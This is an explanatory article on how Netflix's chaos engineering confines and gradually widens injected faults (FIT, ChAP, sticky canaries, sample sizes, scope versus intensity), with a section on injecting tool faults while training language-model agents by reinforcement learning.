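# Progressive blast-radius escalation in chaos engineering, and what it suggests for training AI agents

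## What chaos engineering is, and how agents are trained

Chaos engineering is the practice of deliberately causing faults in running software to learn whether it copes with them. It took shape at Netflix, where an early tool called Chaos Monkey switched off servers at random during working hours. *Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024), a review of 96 academic and industry sources, dates its beginnings there to 2008 and lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon and LinkedIn among the companies that have since adopted it. The standard advice is to begin with a fault that reaches few users, to stop if those users are harmed, and to widen the experiment only when the system copes.

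Researchers who train AI agents have recently begun to do something similar. They make an agent's tools fail on purpose during training, hoping it will learn to work around the failures. Like chaos engineers, they have to decide how much failure to start with and when to add more.

### A service made of services

Netflix looks like one service to a subscriber, but it is made up of many small services running on thousands of servers. One handles search, another predicts, as a percentage, how well a film will suit the viewer, and another records the viewer's rating. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes this arrangement, called a microservice architecture, and Netflix's reasons for it. Each team owns its own services and can release new code without waiting for the others, and a fault in the ratings service need not stop viewers from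 watching a film.

The services call one another over the network. In an example from the book on chaos engineering that Netflix engineers wrote for O'Reilly, a request from a phone reaches one service, which calls two others. Those two call three more between them, which make further calls. The phone gets its answer only when every call has returned or timed out.

Any of these calls can fail, so engineers build in defences. A timeout limits how long a caller waits for a reply, because each waiting caller ties up memory and connections, and enough of them will exhaust a server. A retry sends the same request again, which helps when the fault is brief or affects a single server. When the fault lasts, retrying is useless and the caller needs a fallback, a default response used in place of the missing one. For example, if Netflix cannot produce a row of films chosen for a particular viewer,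 it shows currently popular films instead.

These defences rarely run, which makes them unreliable. Nearly every call succeeds on an ordinary day, so the code for handling failures sits idle while the system around it changes. In Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, engineer Jacob Gabrielson describes an example from around 2001, when Amazon's shopping site had begun to show delivery times beside its products. Each web server kept those times in a local cache and queried the central database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every web server then queried the database at once, and the database locked up. The whole site went down, and Amazon's warehouses worldwide stopped because they relied on the same database. Without the fallback, shoppers would have lost only the delivery times.

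Retries can do similar damage. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a chain of calls five services deep that ends at a struggling database. If each layer makes three attempts, the attempts multiply, and the database receives 3⁵ = 243 times its normal load.

Gabrielson concludes that fallbacks are mostly a bad idea, and Amazon almost never uses them, while Netflix uses them widely. Both companies still distrust a fallback that nobody exercises, and when one is unavoidable, Gabrielson advises running it in production as often as possible.

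Defences that work individually can cause an outage together. The O'Reilly book describes an imaginary outage, based on real ones, that starts when a burst of requests hits one server. The server switches to answering from its cache, which uses so little processing power that average load falls. An automatic scaling rule, meant to save money when load is low, then removes servers. The remaining servers get more requests each, so they switch to their caches too. Users notice stale pages and reload them, which adds more requests, and eventually the service collapses. Every component worked as designed, so no test of a single component would have caught the problem.

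### The experiment

Chaos engineers respond by experimenting on the whole system. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short statement of the method that practitioners treat as canonical, defines the aim as confidence that a system can withstand "turbulent conditions in production", production being the live system that real customers use. It sets out an experiment in four steps:

1. Choose a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour. Its normal range is the steady state.
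2. Predict that the steady state will continue, with the fault and without it.
3. Inject a fault of a kind that really happens, such as a crashed server or a broken network connection.
4. Look for a difference between the users exposed to the fault and a control group.

Netflix's usual measure is stream starts per second, the number of users who successfully start a video each second. Netflix would ideally measure satisfaction, but it can't do so directly. It sells monthly subscriptions, so it has no sales figure that changes by the minute, and complaints to customer service come in too slowly. Stream starts are a decent stand-in because people pay Netflix to watch things. The figure follows such a regular daily pattern that engineers spot trouble by comparing today's curve with last week's. Other businesses need other measures. For a payments system, AWS's *REL12-BP04 Test resiliency using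 chaos engineering*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, suggests 300 transactions per second with 99% succeeding and a round trip of half a second.

All of these measure what the customer gets. A drop in stream starts means that people who wanted to watch something could not, whereas an overworked processor may not affect anyone.

*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), Netflix's first long account of the method, illustrates the steps with the bookmarks service, which records where a viewer stopped watching. If the service fails, Netflix can start the film from the beginning, so the engineers predict that losing bookmarks will leave stream starts more or less unchanged. They take a small percentage of users and divide them into a control group, which they leave alone, and an experimental group, whose requests to the bookmarks service all fail. Then they compare stream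 starts in the two groups. Both groups are watching at the same hour, so the engineers won't mistake the evening rise in viewing for an effect of the fault. In their later paper, Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues call the control group the baseline group and the experimental group the canary group.

If the two figures match, the engineers have somewhat more reason to trust the fallback. If they differ, the engineers have found a weakness while it affected only a few people. The prediction is always that nothing much will happen, and engineers are supposed to believe it before they start. AWS advises engineers not to run an experiment if they know the system will fail, because they would learn nothing new, and to fix the known weakness first.

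The most contentious part of the method is its preference for experimenting on the live system. Software engineers usually try to catch faults as far from customers as they can. The Netflix engineers say their system is too large to reproduce for testing. But they would want live experiments even if they could copy it, because a copy lacks much of what causes outages. The book argues that experimenting on a copy therefore builds confidence in the wrong system. A copy's databases hold sample data, its simulated users are more predictable than real ones, and it lacks the constant stream of changes that engineers make to the live system. It also leaves out the other companies' systems that Netflix depends on. On Christmas Eve 2012, a fault in an Amazon service that distributes traffic among servers caused a major Netflix outage.

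This is persuasive for a streaming company, where a mistake interrupts a film. The book acknowledges that nobody should feed false readings to the sensors of a self-driving car with passengers inside. AWS is more cautious than Netflix. It recommends trying each fault outside production first, and using artificial traffic on the live infrastructure when using real customers would be too risky.

Engineers who experiment on customers also have a duty to them. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues list four principles: base the prediction on steady state, vary real-world events, run in production, and automate. They mention applying a fault to only some users, but as one way to reduce risk. By March 2019, *Principles of Chaos Engineering* had a fifth principle, to minimise the blast radius, which obliges engineers to contain the damage.

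### Scope and intensity

Blast radius, or scope, is how much an experiment can affect, such as the share of users or the number of servers. Intensity is how severe the fault is for whatever it reaches. The *Glossary* from Gremlin, a company that sells fault-injection software, makes the same distinction but uses the term "magnitude" for intensity.

People can easily confuse scope with intensity when they call an experiment "small". Suppose a service has a million users. One experiment adds a delay of 100 milliseconds for 10% of them, and another makes the service fail completely for 0.1%. The delay affects 100,000 people, most of whom will probably not notice it, while the outage leaves 1,000 people with no service. Neither experiment is simply smaller, because the first has a hundred times the scope but far lower intensity. The first tests whether the system can absorb a widespread slowdown,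 and the second tests whether the fallback works when a caller needs it.

Intensity need not rise smoothly, either, because a fault's severity depends partly on the settings of the system that receives it. Amazon's article on timeouts mentions a system whose calls timed out after about 20 milliseconds. A delay of 100 milliseconds in that system would amount to a complete failure, since every delayed call would time out.

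### How an agent learns to use tools

A language model on its own produces text. An agent is a language model that can also act, by writing requests to tools such as a search engine, a database or an airline's booking system. In each turn, the model writes a request, and software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next turn. An agent rebooking a flight might look up the customer's reservation, search for alternatives, make the change and confirm it. One complete attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the final answer, is called a rollout.

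Developers can train agents to imitate recorded examples of good tool use. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a shift towards reinforcement learning, in which the agent makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. Success is measured by a number called the reward. In the simplest case, a program checks the result and gives 1 if the task is done and 0 if it is not. *TRACE* (2026) notes that this reward usually arrives only at the end of an attempt, or rollout. If an agent takes twenty steps to rebook a flight, the reward doesn't show which of them made the difference. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that this problem gets worse as tasks get longer.

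A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gets round part of the difficulty by comparison. The agent attempts the same task several times. Its choices involve some randomness, so the rollouts differ, and some may succeed where others fail. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, give the calculation. Each rollout receives a score, its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

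If two rollouts out of eight succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the choices in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely, with a limit on how much any single update can gain from changing those probabilities. Training applies only to what the agent wrote, so it changes what the model tends to do after reading a tool's error message but doesn't teach it to produce one.

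With this formula, when all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *SENTINEL* (2026) states that such a task contributes nothing to learning. The agent therefore learns nothing under this method from a broken tool that makes a task impossible, however realistic the breakage, or from a fault so mild that every attempt succeeds.

Most training includes no faults. Chen and colleagues observe that developers typically train agents on clear instructions and stable tools, and that performance often drops in messier conditions. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) measured such a drop. Their software sat between agents and tools and could return errors, corrupt results, and delay or withhold replies. They based the mix of faults on bug reports from public tool servers. Across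 25 tasks and three agent frameworks, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. Of the two models tested, the larger (120 billion parameters) kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller (20 billion).

This test is harsh, since over 90% of the faults in the mix were permanent. The share is that high partly because people tend to report faults that persist. Two open-weight models are also weak evidence about agents in general. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that making a model bigger is enough for it to cope with broken tools.

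Testing agents this way already draws on chaos engineering, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic use of the field's principles to evaluate language-model agents. A further question is whether the practice of starting small, widening on success and stopping on harm gives good rules for raising fault levels while an agent learns. The analogy might not hold, because a chaos experiment puts real customers at risk and measures a system that stays the same until engineers repair it, while a training run changes the agent with every update. If the users and tools are simulated, a failed rollout harms no customers, and the agent learns from it as long as other attempts at the same task succeed.

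## How a fault is confined to a small group of users

Chaos Monkey tested what happens when Netflix loses one server, and it had already exposed most weaknesses of that kind by the time Netflix's engineers turned to larger faults. Lorin Hochstein recalls in *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix* that a sister tool, Latency Monkey, was too dangerous. Netflix then built Failure Injection Testing (FIT), which lets an engineer specify whose requests should fail. At its narrowest, FIT can fail a single account's calls to the bookmarks service, and the engineer can then check on a device whether films still play.

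Some problems appear only when many calls fail, so FIT could also fail calls for, say, 10% of customer traffic. The engineers then had to look at a graph of the whole service and guess whether the experiment had caused a dip. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to trying out new software on a small share of traffic, gives an example of why this is hard. A 20% error rate in 5% of traffic is a 1% error rate across the whole service, which engineers might not be able to tell from ordinary errors. Hochstein writes that injecting too much failure makes customers suffer unnecessarily, while injecting too little leaves nobody able to tell whether there is a vulnerability.

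The Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP) eases this problem by giving the fault to a small group of users and measuring that group separately.

### The bookmarks experiment, step by step

Basiri and colleagues (2019) explain ChAP using the example of the bookmarks service. If it fails, viewers should lose only their place in a film. Netflix's API service, which runs on a cluster of 180 servers, calls bookmarks.

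An engineer specifies the fault (calls to bookmarks fail) and the service to observe (API). The experiment doesn't change the bookmarks servers, so they keep working for everyone else. The fault occurs on the caller's side because the caller contains the fallback. Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues (2017), in *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments*, make this point about the service that chooses the rows of films on the home screen. API contains the code that supplies substitute rows, so an engineer who wants to test that code has to break API's call to the service.

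ChAP next creates two small copies of the API cluster, called the baseline cluster and the canary cluster. Each will serve 1% of users, so each should be 1% of the original's size, which is 1.8 servers, rounded up to two. ChAP copies the original's settings to the new servers before they start.

The load on each server stays realistic because the size of the copy matches its share of users. A server in the original cluster normally handles 1/180 of the traffic, about 0.56%. Two canary servers sharing 1% handle 0.5% each, nine-tenths of the usual load. The experiment therefore involves only a small share of Netflix's users, while each canary server is nearly as busy as it would be in a real outage of the bookmarks service.

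The baseline cluster is useful even though 178 or so healthy servers are already handling traffic, because two new servers might behave differently from the old ones even without a fault. Google warns that differences between two sets of machines can affect the result as much as the change under test. Comparing two new servers with two other new servers removes most of that difference.

At first the copies receive no traffic, because Netflix's services find one another by name and every caller looks for "api", while the copies have different names. Before routing any users to the copies, ChAP starts a job that counts successful and failed video starts in each group and reports every second. Netflix's main monitoring system is too slow for this because its most recent reliable data are typically five minutes old.

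ChAP then notifies Zuul, the software through which every request from a Netflix device enters the system, of the experiment. Zuul randomly assigns 1% of users to the baseline group and 1% to the canary group. It marks their requests with headers, short labels that travel with each request.

| Group | Share of users | Cluster that handles their API requests | Calls from API to bookmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
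| Baseline | 1% | Baseline copy, 2 servers | Work normally |
| Canary | 1% | Canary copy, 2 servers | Fail |
| Everyone else | 98% | Original, 180 servers | Work normally |

Requests from baseline users carry a header that sends calls meant for the API service to the baseline cluster. Requests from canary users carry headers that send those calls to the canary cluster and also make calls to the bookmarks service fail. Services pass the headers on whenever they call each other, so the instructions still apply several calls deep.

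### How FIT causes the fault

Most of Netflix's services are written in Java and use the same libraries to call other services. Netflix put hooks into those libraries, at places it calls injection points. For example, when a canary user opens the app, code on a canary server tries to look up the user's bookmarks. The library checks the request's headers, finds the instruction to fail this call, and returns an error without contacting the bookmarks service. The code that requested the bookmarks then has to handle what looks like a real failure. If the instruction is to add a delay, the library waits and then makes the call.

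FIT can inject only errors and delays, though it can inject them into database and cache calls as well as calls between services. It also needs a request from a customer's device to carry the headers. In 2017, Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues noted that FIT therefore couldn't fail the calls a service makes while starting up, before any customer is involved.

When the hooks are in shared libraries, a new version can take months to reach every service, and Netflix has to write the hooks again for each programming language. A proxy, a separate program that handles a service's network traffic, can inject the fault instead. Envoy's *Fault Injection* documents an open-source proxy that can likewise limit faults to requests with particular headers. The proxy works with any language, but it can only imitate failures that are visible over the network, so it can't imitate a full disk, for example.

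The containment system also carries its own risk. FIT's checks run inside every application that uses the libraries, even for the 98% of users who are in no experiment, so a bug in the checks could affect far more people than the experiment would. Hochstein's slides include an error log from a crash that occurred while FIT was checking whether to inject a failure. He advises anyone building such a tool to test that code very thoroughly.

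### Why users stay in their group

Once Zuul assigns a user to the canary group, the user stays there until the experiment ends. Netflix engineers call this a sticky canary. ChAP originally divided requests, sending 0.15% to each group, according to a 2017 description. By the time of the 2019 paper, it divided users instead.

In the talk *A Sticky Situation*, Haley Tucker, an engineer on Netflix's resilience team, compares ChAP with Netflix's usual way of trying out new software, which routes each request separately. With separate routing, a viewer who retries after a failure will probably reach an ordinary server and succeed, so the engineers lose some evidence of the fault. In a real outage of the bookmarks service, the retry would fail too, as it does with a sticky canary. This makes the sticky canary experiment more realistic, and its errors are easier to see because they accumulate.

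Stickiness also exposes faults that pass from one step to the next. To start a film, a Netflix device first fetches a manifest describing the available streams and then requests a licence to play one. Tucker describes a team moving manifests to a new service. The new service returned one list in a different order, which broke the licence requests. If each request had been routed separately, a viewer's second attempt might have used a manifest from the old service and worked. In the sticky canary, the second attempt also failed. Netflix saw about four errors for every successful start it lost, because the devices kept retrying.

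Users in the canary group can't escape the fault by pressing play again. They remain exposed to it for the length of the experiment, usually between 30 minutes and an hour, and Tucker acknowledges that the method is riskier for them.

### What ChAP compares, and how it cleans up

ChAP compares video starts and errors between the two groups of users, and also compares request rates, response times, errors and processor use between the two clusters. The cluster comparison can reveal that the canary servers are close to trouble even when viewers haven't noticed anything.

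Engineers should also check that the fault happened. If a setup mistake meant that no calls failed, the two groups would match and the fallback would appear to work. The 2017 version of ChAP counts successful requests, successful fallbacks and failed fallbacks for each group. The baseline group should have mostly successful requests, and the canary group should have mostly successful fallbacks.

The groups are not fully separate, because both still use many of the same databases and other services. Google points out that a faulty canary can slow these down and so harm the control group. Comparing the two groups may then not reveal the fault, because both have got worse, so Google recommends also checking the measurements against fixed targets.

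When the experiment ends, ChAP withdraws its announcement, and Zuul stops adding the headers. Users in both groups go back to the original cluster. ChAP deletes the two copies and passes the measurements to Kayenta, Netflix's statistical tool for comparing canaries with baselines.

ChAP also stops an experiment early if it is hurting customers, and it caps the total traffic that experiments can affect. An engineer still has to choose the size of each experiment, and the smallest possible size is often a mistake.

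### When an experiment is too small

The safest experiment affects only one person. In an interview on Gremlin's podcast *Break Things on Purpose*, Tucker says teams with a new service usually start this way. An engineer might make a service call fail for their own phone and check that the app still works. This affects no customers and will catch a fallback that doesn't work at all.

A test limited to one engineer's phone won't reveal a weakness that depends on load. Basiri and colleagues describe an experiment that added about 900 milliseconds to certain calls. Each call occupied a thread, one of a limited number of workers on the server, until it finished. Soon all the threads were in use, so the server rejected new calls and served fallbacks. By default, Netflix's software allows ten threads per type of call. If each call takes 0.9 seconds, ten threads can complete about 11 calls a second.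 One engineer will never reach that limit, but a canary server with its normal share of customers might.

The other obstacle is chance. Some attempts to play a video fail on any day, and two random groups will rarely have the same number of failures. If the groups are small, a real difference can be indistinguishable from chance variation.

Statisticians have a standard formula for how large the groups must be. Let p₁ be the success rate in the baseline group and p₂ the rate in the canary group. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the number of people needed in each group, which with the usual settings is:

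n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Their subject is education, but the formula applies to any comparison of two proportions. The term in square brackets measures how much chance affects the results. If n people in each group try to play a video, dividing that term by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the difference between the two observed success rates (the typical size of the difference from chance alone). The engineers want the true difference to be large compared with this error.

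The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 determine how large the true difference must be, measured in standard errors. Engineers who raise the alarm only when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors will have a false alarm in about 5% of experiments where the fault does nothing. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference will fall below that threshold half the time. Increasing the true difference by another 0.84 standard errors raises the probability of detection to 80%. Setting the true difference equal to the total, 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives the formula.

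Suppose 99% of baseline users succeed and the fault lowers this to 98% in the canary group. Then:

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300

If the fault lowers success only to 98.9%, the calculation becomes:

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0109) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 163,000

The experiment needs 70 times as many people when the fall is a tenth of the size. The table adds two larger falls. Its third column shows how many people must be using the service for a 1% group to be big enough, and its last column how many people in the canary group would experience a failure because of the fault.

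| Success falls from 99% to | Users per group | Active users needed, at 1% per group | Extra failures in the canary group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | about 100 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 95% | about 280 | 28,000 | 11 |
| 98% | about 2,300 | 230,000 | 23 |
| 98.9% | about 163,000 | 16.3 million | 163 |

The first row is only a rough guide because the formula uses an approximation that is inaccurate when a group has very few failures. Still, a few hundred people are enough to find a badly broken fallback, while finding a slight weakness takes far more.

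The last column lists only 163 extra failures among the 163,000 people in the largest experiment. That figure assumes the engineers are right about how mild the fault is. The experiment needs that many people to detect such a small problem, but if the fallback fails completely, all 163,000 could lose their films until the experiment stops.

Naqvi and colleagues advise researchers to design experiments around the smallest difference that would matter, rather than the smallest they could detect. For Netflix, what matters is partly a business decision. A fall of a tenth of a percentage point may not matter for a fault that happens for ten minutes a year, but it could matter for one that happens every evening.

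### Getting the count right

It is tempting to reach the required number by counting every attempt to play a video. This doesn't work, because ChAP assigns users to groups, and attempts by the same user tend to succeed or fail together. Naqvi and colleagues give a correction for such clusters of results, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of results per cluster, or attempts per user. The ICC, or intracluster correlation, measures how alike those results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If every user makes four attempts and all four always have the same outcome, the design effect is 4. The experiment then needs four times as many attempts, so it needs as many users as it would if each made only one attempt.

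At Netflix, Basiri and colleagues found that one device that keeps failing can noticeably raise the error count for its whole group. If such a device happens to be in the canary group, the fault looks harmful even when it isn't.

A company can legitimately learn more from the same number of users by using data it already has about them. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) applies this method to the delay between pressing play and seeing the video. Some devices are always slow, and the correlation between a device's measurements before and after the test began was about 0.7. In the simplest case, adjusting for the earlier measurements leaves 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of the variance between devices, so the experiment needs about half as many devices. This reduction depends on having earlier measurements that predict the later ones.

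An average delay can hide the people who are worst affected. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, point out that two versions of the Netflix app could have the same average waiting time while one produced more very long waits. An extra second matters most to someone whose connection is already slow, so the paper compares the whole range of waiting times. This stricter test can require far more data. The paper's formula for a single test at the end requires about 350,000 measurements per group to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the share of waits below any given length differs by no more than one percentage point between the groups.

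### Rare devices

Netflix runs on thousands of types of device, and a fallback can work on nearly all of them but fail on one. Tucker once tested new software on a few devices in Netflix's lab, then gradually moved a service to it. Problems kept turning up, one or two at a time. Some devices broke because a list of audio languages arrived in a different order.

Sampling users at random is a poor way to find these problems. Suppose 5 million people are using the service, 5,000 of them own a particular brand of television, and a fault stops all playback on that brand only. With 1% of users in the canary group, the fault reaches 50,000 people, about 50 of whom own the television. The group's success rate falls from 99.0% to 98.9%. Detecting that drop reliably takes 163,000 people per group, and with 50,000 the engineers have only about a one-in-three chance of seeing it.

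Raw counts of successful starts make it harder still, because the number of people who press play also varies. Two groups with about 49,500 successful starts each could easily differ by a few hundred through chance alone, and the broken television accounts for a difference of only 50. Basiri and colleagues say that a device with few enough users could fail completely without noticeably changing the total. Counting errors works better, since 50 extra failures stand out more against the usual 500. But that returns the engineers to a measure that one faulty device can distort.

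Engineers could check each type of device separately. In this example, nearly all of the 50 owners in the baseline group would succeed and all 50 in the canary group would fail, an obvious difference. But if engineers check 1,000 types of device and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, they should expect about 50 false alarms per experiment. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence for each comparison. Dividing the 5% by 1,000 raises the 1.96 in the formula to about 4.06 and roughly triples the number of people needed, although a type of television that fails completely would still stand out.

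A television that fails slightly more often than usual would not be noticed. To detect a fall in its success rate from 99% to 98%, the engineers need about 2,300 of its owners in each group, even without the stronger standard of evidence. Ordinary sampling gives them 50. They could pick more owners of this television, since Nora Jones says in *Testing in Production the Netflix Way* that ChAP can limit a fault to one type of device. But the two groups would then include 4,600 of the 5,000 owners, and 46% of all owners would receive the fault.

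That is a serious risk for people with that television, even though it involves less than 0.05% of Netflix's users. Basiri and colleagues say that Netflix has been reluctant to oversample rare devices because doing so increases the blast radius for their owners. This seems fair to me only if the company has other ways to look after those owners, such as testing the television in its lab.

Services with little traffic have the same problem. Tucker advises against sticky canaries for them, because there may never be enough data to show whether the fault is doing harm. Users would keep experiencing the fault while the engineers had no basis for stopping the experiment. She suggests sending artificial requests to these services instead.

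The smallest useful group therefore depends on what the engineers need to detect, so they have to decide that before choosing a percentage of users. For a large service, 1% of users is enough to find a fallback that fails outright. Detecting a slight fault on an unusual television may take more users than Netflix is willing to put at risk.

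## How scope and intensity are widened

Before engineers run an experiment on 1% of users, they should try the fault on something smaller. If the system copes with the 1% experiment, they can try the fault on something larger. They have to keep going because some weaknesses appear only at scale. In the O'Reilly book, Netflix's engineers give the example of a service that copes when a few of its calls time out but collapses when many do.

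### The usual steps

The sequence in the table combines the steps that Netflix engineers describe. A region is a group of Amazon data centres in one part of the world, divided into several zones with separate power and networks so that one zone can fail without the others. The shares in the last two rows assume a service spread evenly over three regions with three zones each.

| Step | What the fault can reach | What the step adds |
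|---|---|---|
| Test environment | No customers | A check that the fault, the measurements and the off switch all work |
| A few internal devices | The engineers' own devices | Real apps calling the live services |
| One server | 1 server in a cluster of 180, or 0.6% of its traffic | The loss of a machine while customers are using it |
| Small group of users | About 1% of users | Realistic load, and a baseline group for comparison |
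| Larger share of users | Perhaps 10% of users | Strain on databases and services that everyone shares |
| Zone | 11% of servers | Whether the other zones can take over |
| Region | 33% of servers | Whether the other regions, and the staff, can cope |

According to InfoQ's notes on a podcast about failure testing, engineers generally want to test in production but can't start there, which explains the first row. Ali Basiri, a chaos engineer at Netflix, described the next step in an interview for a conference in November 2016. His team connected several kinds of device to the live system and injected the fault for those devices alone. If everything worked, the team ran a larger experiment.

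The O'Reilly book places two kinds of small experiment, which it calls diffuse and concentrated, between the devices and the larger share of users. The two can involve the same number of people but differ in where those people's requests go.

In a diffuse version of the bookmarks experiment, requests from the 1% of users in the canary group follow the normal routes and spread across all 180 API servers. On each server, about 1% of the calls to bookmarks fail. Each failed call tests a timeout and a fallback, but the failures barely affect the server and won't trip a circuit breaker, which is code that stops calling a service after too many calls fail and goes straight to the fallback.

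In the concentrated version, the same users' requests all go to two servers, where every call to bookmarks fails. Now the circuit breaker should open, and any resource shortage on the servers should become obvious. The scope is still 1% of users, and each gets the same fault as before, but the intensity for the servers has risen from 1% of calls failing to 100%. ChAP runs concentrated experiments, so it needs its own small clusters.

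The larger experiments have no special routing, so they can harm users outside the chosen group by tripping circuit breakers on ordinary servers or using up shared resources. The Netflix engineers admit in the book that even some experiments meant for a small percentage of users spread further, and that they had to make emergency stops.

Basiri described a large experiment that went badly. His team delayed responses from the service that personalises the choice of films. The service calling it was supposed to time out and show popular films instead, but it became overwhelmed and started to fail, and Netflix had to move users to another region to recover. Basiri called the outcome catastrophic, although he said the lessons improved Netflix's availability in the long term. A concentrated experiment would probably have exposed the same weakness on a couple of servers.

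### Deciding when to move on

The O'Reilly book is clear that if the device tests fail, there is no point in exposing real users. For later steps, it advises widening the experiment after gaining some confidence from the smaller ones. Engineers should at least decide beforehand what range of measurements is acceptable. In their 2024 review, Owotogbe and colleagues add that before any fault is injected, engineers should have verified the type of fault, the system should be stable, and there should be a plan for restoring it.

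None of this amounts to a numerical gate. It leaves open how many successful runs are enough, and how many users they should include.

The sample-size formula can help engineers decide whether to widen an experiment. If a 1% group contains only 500 people, they have about a one-in-four chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 99% to 98%. If a fall of that size matters, they should repeat the experiment with more people before treating a clean result as grounds for widening it. Even a convincing pass doesn't guarantee that the wider experiment will pass, because a wider fault can exhaust resources that a narrow one does not.

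At Netflix, the team that owns a service largely makes the decision, since each team is responsible for keeping its own services available. The chaos engineers supply tools, advice and, in the book's words, "peer pressure". When they try a new kind of experiment, they gather everyone with a stake in it and warn the operations team. Once the experiment has run successfully, they automate it.

Automated experiments still require judgement. Hochstein calls experimental design a skill and says that experiment length and the amount of traffic both needed a lot of tuning. Netflix also limited how many experiments could run at the same time. The O'Reilly book includes a scale for rating a company's chaos programme, and only the highest level includes experiments that adjust their own scope and impact to find a tipping point.

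### Changing one thing at a time

After a mild experiment on a few users, an engineer could make the fault worse, expose more users to it, or do both. Doing both is quicker, but a failure would then have two possible causes. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025), a review of 50 articles and web pages by practitioners, reports a recommendation to introduce one variable at a time.

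For example, suppose a service makes 1,000 calls a second to a database, and each call takes 50 milliseconds. On average, 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 calls are in progress at any moment, which keeps 50 of the service's 90 workers busy. The engineers add a delay to some of the calls:

| Added delay | 1% of calls delayed | 10% of calls delayed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 milliseconds | 51 workers busy | 60 workers busy |
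| 500 milliseconds | 55 workers busy | 100 workers needed |

The service copes with either a longer delay or more delayed calls, but fails with both, because the number of extra workers it needs is the delay multiplied by the number of calls delayed each second. If the engineers increase both at once, they see a failure but can't tell why. For example, the 500-millisecond delay might have exceeded a timeout somewhere and triggered a broken fallback, which even one delayed call would have revealed.

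If engineers lengthen the delay first and keep it to 1% of calls, they learn that the fallback works. When the service then fails with the delay on 10% of calls, they know to look for a resource that runs out. They need an extra experiment before they test the longer delay on 10% of calls, but they can interpret the result.

Raising intensity before scope usually makes sense because, if the long delay breaks the fallback, the failure affects 1% of calls instead of 10%. The O'Reilly sequence follows this order. It moves from diffuse experiments to concentrated ones, which make the fault far more intense for a server, before adding users.

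The last two rows of the earlier table don't follow the rule. An engineer can make bookmarks fail for one device, then 1% of users, then 10%, and the fault stays the same. Losing a zone or a region is a different fault, as is losing a server. A company that has run the bookmarks experiment on 100% of users has learned very little about what happens when a region goes down. The full sequence is therefore more a guide to how much risk a company will accept than a series of steps for any one experiment.

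### The order in which Netflix built its tools

If Netflix had followed the sequence, it would have built its most contained tools first. It did almost the opposite.

| Date | Tool | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| By December 2010 | Chaos Monkey | One server at a time, chosen at random |
| July 2011 | Chaos Gorilla (announced) | A zone |
| 2013 | Chaos Kong | A region |
| October 2014 | FIT | Requests from chosen users or devices |
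| November 2016 | ChAP (still in development) | Small groups of users with their own servers |

Owotogbe and colleagues date the start of chaos engineering at Netflix to 2008, but Netflix's public description of Chaos Monkey dates from December 2010. Tony McCrory (2012), in a message to a mailing list for network operators, quoted an April 2011 Netflix post that links to that description. Izrailevsky and Tseitlin (2011) announced a family of tools in *The Netflix Simian Army* in July 2011, but they wrote that much of it "remains an aspiration", so a tool's appearance in that post doesn't prove that Netflix was using it.

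Data Center Knowledge reported Chaos Kong as a new addition after a Netflix talk in New York in 2013. Netflix couldn't use it until it could serve its customers from more than one region. iTnews' *Netflix flicks to active-active operations* describes the project that made this possible, which let Netflix send customers on the American East Coast to Oregon if Virginia failed. During one test of the switch, Netflix recorded over a million database reads and writes without losing any data.

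By 2013, Netflix was preparing to do without an entire region, but it had no safe way to fail one service for 1% of its users. The tools for limiting a failure to a few devices came later, partly because Latency Monkey, an earlier attempt at injecting delays, had proved too dangerous. So engineers didn't start with a few devices and work up to a region.

Netflix did start small, moving from servers to zones to regions, and one server is a small loss in a cluster of 180. It also waited for some success before going further. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues write that Chaos Monkey worked so well that every Netflix engineer came to design for the loss of a server, and that this success encouraged the company to inject other failures.

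The zone tests went less smoothly. Slides from a Netflix talk to NANOG, a group of North American network operators, list problems that simulated zone outages revealed. Some applications had no settings for calling services in another zone. Elsewhere, mismatched timeouts caused fallbacks to take effect, which prevented the switch to a healthy zone. After these problems, Netflix adopted a more gradual approach. Instead of cutting a zone off, its engineers carefully removed servers from service and moved traffic away in stages. They intended to return to true outage simulations soon.

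Netflix can't switch off an Amazon region, so Chaos Kong simulates a region's failure by redirecting its customers to other regions. When Basiri, Behnam and colleagues described the exercise, Netflix was running it once a month, while Chaos Monkey ran continuously on weekdays. If three regions are equally busy, losing one increases the traffic to each of the others by 50%, and an experiment on 1% of users wouldn't test whether they can handle it.

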